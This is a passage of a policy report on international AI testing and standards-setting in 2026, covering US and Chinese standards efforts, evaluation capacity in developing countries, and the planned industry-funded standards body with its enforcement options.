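CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although it released its draft on uplift studies about two weeks later. A foreign regulator that relied on the centre's scores would want to know that politicians could not withhold awkward ones.

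"Voluntary" may also overstate how free American developers are. Participants in the forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues mentioned a government hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which had left several US partners worried about losing access to American models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say that a Senate bill requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

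#### China's standards and its new organisation

China has put more of its effort into the formal standards bodies. On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, said that the country was leading 29 international standards on basic matters common to all AI and promoting another 49 for particular industries (付, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026). *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (南方都市报, 2026) describes China as leading all 78, which is slightly stronger than Sun's reported wording for the 49 industry standards.

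The total is weak evidence of China's influence in AI testing, because the officials didn't say how many of the 78 cover benchmarks or evaluation. Their examples include smart cities, factory maintenance, logistics and water supply. The Chinese count almost certainly includes work from committees other than SC 42, which had only 61 projects under way in September 2025.

Leading a project brings influence, since the leader usually writes the first draft and chooses the terms that everyone else argues about. But the best part of China's case is that it's working through bodies where each country has one vote, under rules that its rivals helped write. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute offered ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard that China led, as an example of a standard that succeeded on its merits. Fan said EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical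 reference for checking compliance.

China is also making its domestic standards easier for foreigners to use. Officials said they had published 15 national AI standards in foreign languages and were working on versions of 78 national standards in 12 languages, separate from the international projects. A ministry with no seat on a drafting committee might well prefer a free text in its own language to a paywalled one in English.

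In July 2026 CAICT, the telecoms academy whose staff helped edit the ITU's benchmark standards, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems in Geneva. It called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources, Tanner and colleagues report. This could help laboratories that can't afford the computing time, but it could also make foreign laboratories dependent on questions that CAICT helped choose. Tanner and colleagues don't name any participants or describe any rules for choosing the tests, so it's hard to say which is more likely.

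Premier Li Qiang proposed a larger project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability and as an alternative to an exclusive club. Many governments have reason to find that appealing, since the Network still has only its ten founding members.

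Participants in the forum were less impressed, noting that the signatories were mainly large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. They described the launch as more about optics than clear commitments, and thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The organisation is only a few months old and may still develop a testing programme, but signing doesn't oblige anyone to accept a Chinese test.

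The US government sees international standards-setting as a competition with China. Its AI Action Plan sets a goal of countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies, according to *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Participants in the forum thought the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents. A Brazilian company that sold an agent in both markets would then have to test it twice and explain two different scores.

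The United States and the international standards bodies are also beginning to use different terms. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, while ISO and IEC still use the old term. This is a small nuisance, but Costa Rica had put shared terminology first on its list for the UN.

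#### Could they share methods but not results?

Two hospitals can agree on how to take a patient's temperature without exchanging patient records. American and Chinese laboratories could do something similar in four steps:

1. Experts from both countries publish a common set of questions, settings and scoring rules.
2. Each laboratory runs the test on the same two models with public weights, one American and one Chinese.
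3. Both publish those scores and look for the cause of any large difference.
4. Each then uses the method on its own unreleased models and keeps the results to itself.

Suppose each laboratory draws 400 questions at random from a large common pool, and one model scores 62% in Washington and 64% in Beijing. The margin of error on the difference is almost seven points, so the laboratories appear to be measuring the same thing. If the scores were 62% and 75%, one laboratory would have made a mistake or the two would have used different settings. Neither government would have revealed anything about a secret model. The US centre already tests Chinese open models, so it could do its half of the second step without Beijing's permission.

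Some test methods, such as those for hacking ability, may be too sensitive to share. The two countries could more easily start with tests of whether an agent ignores hidden instructions or stops when told to, because a rival that learns to build more controllable agents is less of a threat. The exercise also couldn't show whether either side used the method honestly on its unreleased models.

CSIS argues more boldly that benchmarks could serve as confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on for nuclear weapons. The commentary proposes that experts from several countries build benchmarks for military and diplomatic AI. One might test whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation. Another might check that an AI system for detecting missile attacks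 works as expected and can't set off an accidental launch.

Testing warning systems is a better subject for cooperation than it may seem, because each country benefits when the other's system is reliable, even if it never learns the other's test score. For example, a system that examines 10,000 signals a day and mistakes one harmless signal in a million for an attack will raise a false alarm about every 100 days. Both countries would want the system's owner to know its false alarm rate.

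In the same example, the owner would need about three million test signals without an error to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in a million. A benchmark with a few thousand questions would miss the fault, so the countries would need to share methods for realistic simulation.

CSIS concedes in its commentary that verification would be difficult. Governments might hide poor results to protect their reputations, or refuse to take part because the results would reveal what their systems can do. CSIS argues that repeated dealings can reveal common interests and make agreements easier to enforce, which may be true over many years. Until then, governments can avoid both problems by sharing the test method and keeping their scores private, but neither side would have proof that the other ran the test.

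### Countries with and without their own evaluators

Most countries can't make such a bargain because they have little testing capacity of their own. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 Partnership on AI report by Dias, draws on interviews with 20 people who work on AI assurance in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They described barriers that would remain even if every standard were free.

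Cost is the easiest obstacle to measure. HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford University, cost $38,001 in fees to run on commercial models. Running it on open models took about 19,500 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Initial public funding for trust and safety was about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for Britain's institute and $82 million for the American one in 2025. The HELM fees alone would have used almost 2% of India's allocation but only about 0.05% of the American budget.

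| Barrier | Example from Dias | Likely effect on shared testing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 75% of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and 15% in China | Small laboratories run only part of a test, or depend on foreign suppliers |
| Skills | Certifiers lack money and staff for AI work, and trained people leave for better pay abroad | Few local bodies can qualify for accreditation |
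| Language | Fewer than 20% of people speak English; Africa alone has at least 1,500 languages | Faults in other languages go unnoticed |
| Data laws | A Kenyan research group had to use expensive cryptographic techniques to test AI without breaking data protection law | Even a free benchmark can be costly to run |
| Access to committees | In 2024, 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN; seven countries took part in all of them | A few countries decide what everyone measures |

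Adapting a benchmark for another language takes more than translation. BBQ, a widely used test of bias, covers nine characteristics, including race, religion and age, but not caste. Before its first experiment, an Indian team adapting BBQ had to revise the questions, have people check that they made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, have translators correct the results and design new measures.

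Suppose a bank in India tests a loan assistant with 1,000 invented applications, then again with only the surnames changed to suggest a different caste. The assistant approves 70% of the first set and 61% of the second. It might still pass all nine parts of the original BBQ, and a certificate based on BBQ would then be accurate but wouldn't help the customers the assistant treats unfairly.

In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, Deshmukh (2026) uses examples like this to argue for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions can design, audit and validate benchmarks that fit its languages, laws and risks. Deshmukh points out that outsiders can use many American benchmarks but can't fully inspect the leading American models, so American companies retain influence over what everyone measures. Chinese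 benchmarks could export China's preferences in the same way.

Countries with well-funded institutes also have a reasonable case for not accepting certificates from every laboratory. If they had to, a vendor could choose the laboratory with the fewest staff and the easiest test. Weak certificates would also hurt honest laboratories in poorer countries, because buyers would soon distrust all laboratories there. Strict rules on competence protect against this, but Dias warns that they could put assessors in developing countries out of business, since many lack internationally recognised qualifications.

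One way round this is to accredit laboratories for narrow tasks, which is how accreditation works for other kinds of testing. A laboratory in Nairobi could qualify to grade medical answers in Kiswahili without proving that it can also test a model for hacking ability. Foreign buyers would have good reason to accept its work, because their own laboratories probably couldn't do it better.

#### What would help?

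Dias recommends that developing countries:

- decide what to test by assessing the risks AI poses in their own society;
- choose tools that suit those risks;
- invest in equipment, training and lasting funding;
- set criteria that are specific but leave some flexibility;
- share knowledge and resources with other countries, including other developing ones.

The first recommendation would probably save the most money. Southeast Asian countries worry about AI-assisted fraud, while Pacific island states care more about the environment and indigenous languages, so neither group needs to run all of HELM. In Latin America, Somos Civic Lab is developing red-teaming exercises in which officials and affected communities first learn about AI, then discuss the risks and ask developers to fix the faults. These exercises are a relatively cheap way to find out what a later benchmark should measure.

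Dias also suggests starting with checks on how organisations manage AI. These are cheaper than testing models, but a health ministry with enough money for one project might do better to test the tools its hospitals use.

Sharing a laboratory could greatly reduce costs. If a common test costs $40,000 to run and each country's local questions cost another $15,000, ten countries working alone would spend $550,000. If one laboratory ran the common test for all of them, they would spend $190,000 in total and still have their own local results. The difficulty is choosing the laboratory. That makes the offers from Washington and Beijing attractive, and a regional laboratory owned jointly by several governments might be worth the extra expense.

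Money won't remove every obstacle. Some governments have more urgent problems, such as hunger or ethnic violence. Others fear retaliation. Dias recalls that the EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs and other trade measures, and most developing countries are less able than the EU to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. A modest testing requirement in a small country could therefore fail even if the test is good.

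### Developers and public authorities

The companies that build the most advanced models don't lack equipment or staff, and some of them want common tests. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". It also said it would argue for compatible international ways of:

- measuring what models can do;
- managing their risks;
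- keeping humans in control;
- deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

With common measurements, two governments with different laws could look at the same result and agree on what it meant. Agreeing on which results should make a developer stop would take them further than the Paris Declaration. OpenAI offered no such threshold in its pledge. Elsewhere, OpenAI has compared shared standards among developers to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. That comparison also supports making such standards mandatory, since builders in most places can't opt out of the building code.

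#### The planned industry body

The idea of an industry body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

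Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. When a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, they decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and did not appear to have launched by 6 December 2026.

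李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same report, that the planned body would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should also run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the new body would divide the work.

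| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Hassabis proposes an American testing organisation |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google |
| 24 September | The Information reports plans for a body without government oversight |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 8 October | Reports say the head of a White House task force may permit a self-regulatory body |
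| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

#### Who knows how to test?

The companies' best argument is that their engineers know things officials don't, such as which settings bring out a model's abilities, which tests were in its training data and where it failed before release. They also have the computers to run large tests. An outside laboratory that used poor prompts might conclude that a model can't hack into a network when a skilled user could get it to do so within an hour. An arrangement that doesn't need a law can also start sooner.

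Governments also have interests, so a testing centre that answers to politicians could be lenient with a company they favour or harsh with one that has criticised them. A body with published rules and several competing members might be harder to influence.

Companies that help write a safety standard could choose tests that their own models already pass. Suppose there are ten reasonable safety tests, and a model has an independent 70% chance of passing each one. If outsiders pick three at random, the model has a 34% chance of passing all three. If the developer runs all ten privately and then picks the three for the standard, the chance rises to more than 99%, without anyone falsifying a result. Three rival companies choosing together would find this harder, because their models would fail different tests, but they might all still prefer to leave out a test that every model fails.

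Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian rival outside the group, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said "the dispute is over who writes them". Developers of open models have similar fears, according to 李, because the new body would help decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-model developers weren't expected to face the first round, though they could later if their models became capable enough.

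These critics have commercial interests of their own, and a smaller developer may object to a sensible test just because it costs money. But if a full evaluation costs $2 million, it would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million, compared with 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Charging according to revenue, or testing only models above a published capability threshold, would address much of the complaint without making the test easier.

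*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the industry body. The largest companies therefore don't share a single position.

#### Should the rules be enforceable?

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Like the planned AI body, FINRA is private and funded by industry, but the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI body would have no such regulator, and Stan reports that its founders have not set out its enforcement powers. Without a regulator or enforcement powers, it would be more like a trade association than like FINRA.

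Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, summed up a middle position in the title of a Brookings commentary of 1 July 2026, cited by Tanner and colleagues: *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*. The case for enforcement is strongest when a safety test is expensive to fail. If holding back a model for a month costs a developer $200 million in sales, a critical letter from an industry body is unlikely to delay the release. A $50 million fine is also unlikely to delay it if the developer has only a 50% chance of getting caught, because the expected cost is $25 million. An authority that can block the release doesn't need to set a fine large enough to deter the developer.

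Developers disagree about the power to block a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator wouldn't have this power under OpenAI's proposed federal framework. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, resembles aviation regulation and would let the government stop or reverse a release after a failed test. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

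Congress has begun to consider stronger options. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills on 4 December 2026, none of which has become law. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two would have independent organisations do the checking, and the third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

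A workable compromise would let companies contribute tests without choosing which ones are used. Developers, universities and foreign institutes could each submit tests to a common pool, and a public authority could pick from it at random shortly before each evaluation. The companies' knowledge would still improve the tests, but the 34% in the earlier example would no longer become 99%. A random selection would also be easier to defend abroad than a list chosen by three American companies or by the White House.

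For now, the United States is relying on promises. The accord of 29 September commits SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that reviews the findings. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signers left open the possibility of later laws (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force that oversees the accord may also permit an industry body to set safety and security standards, Daws reported in October (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This could give the three companies' plan some official backing, though less than oversight would.

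Each of the six companies has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but doesn't need minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls until 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to check, and the body that was supposed to certify them may not have opened by then. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.
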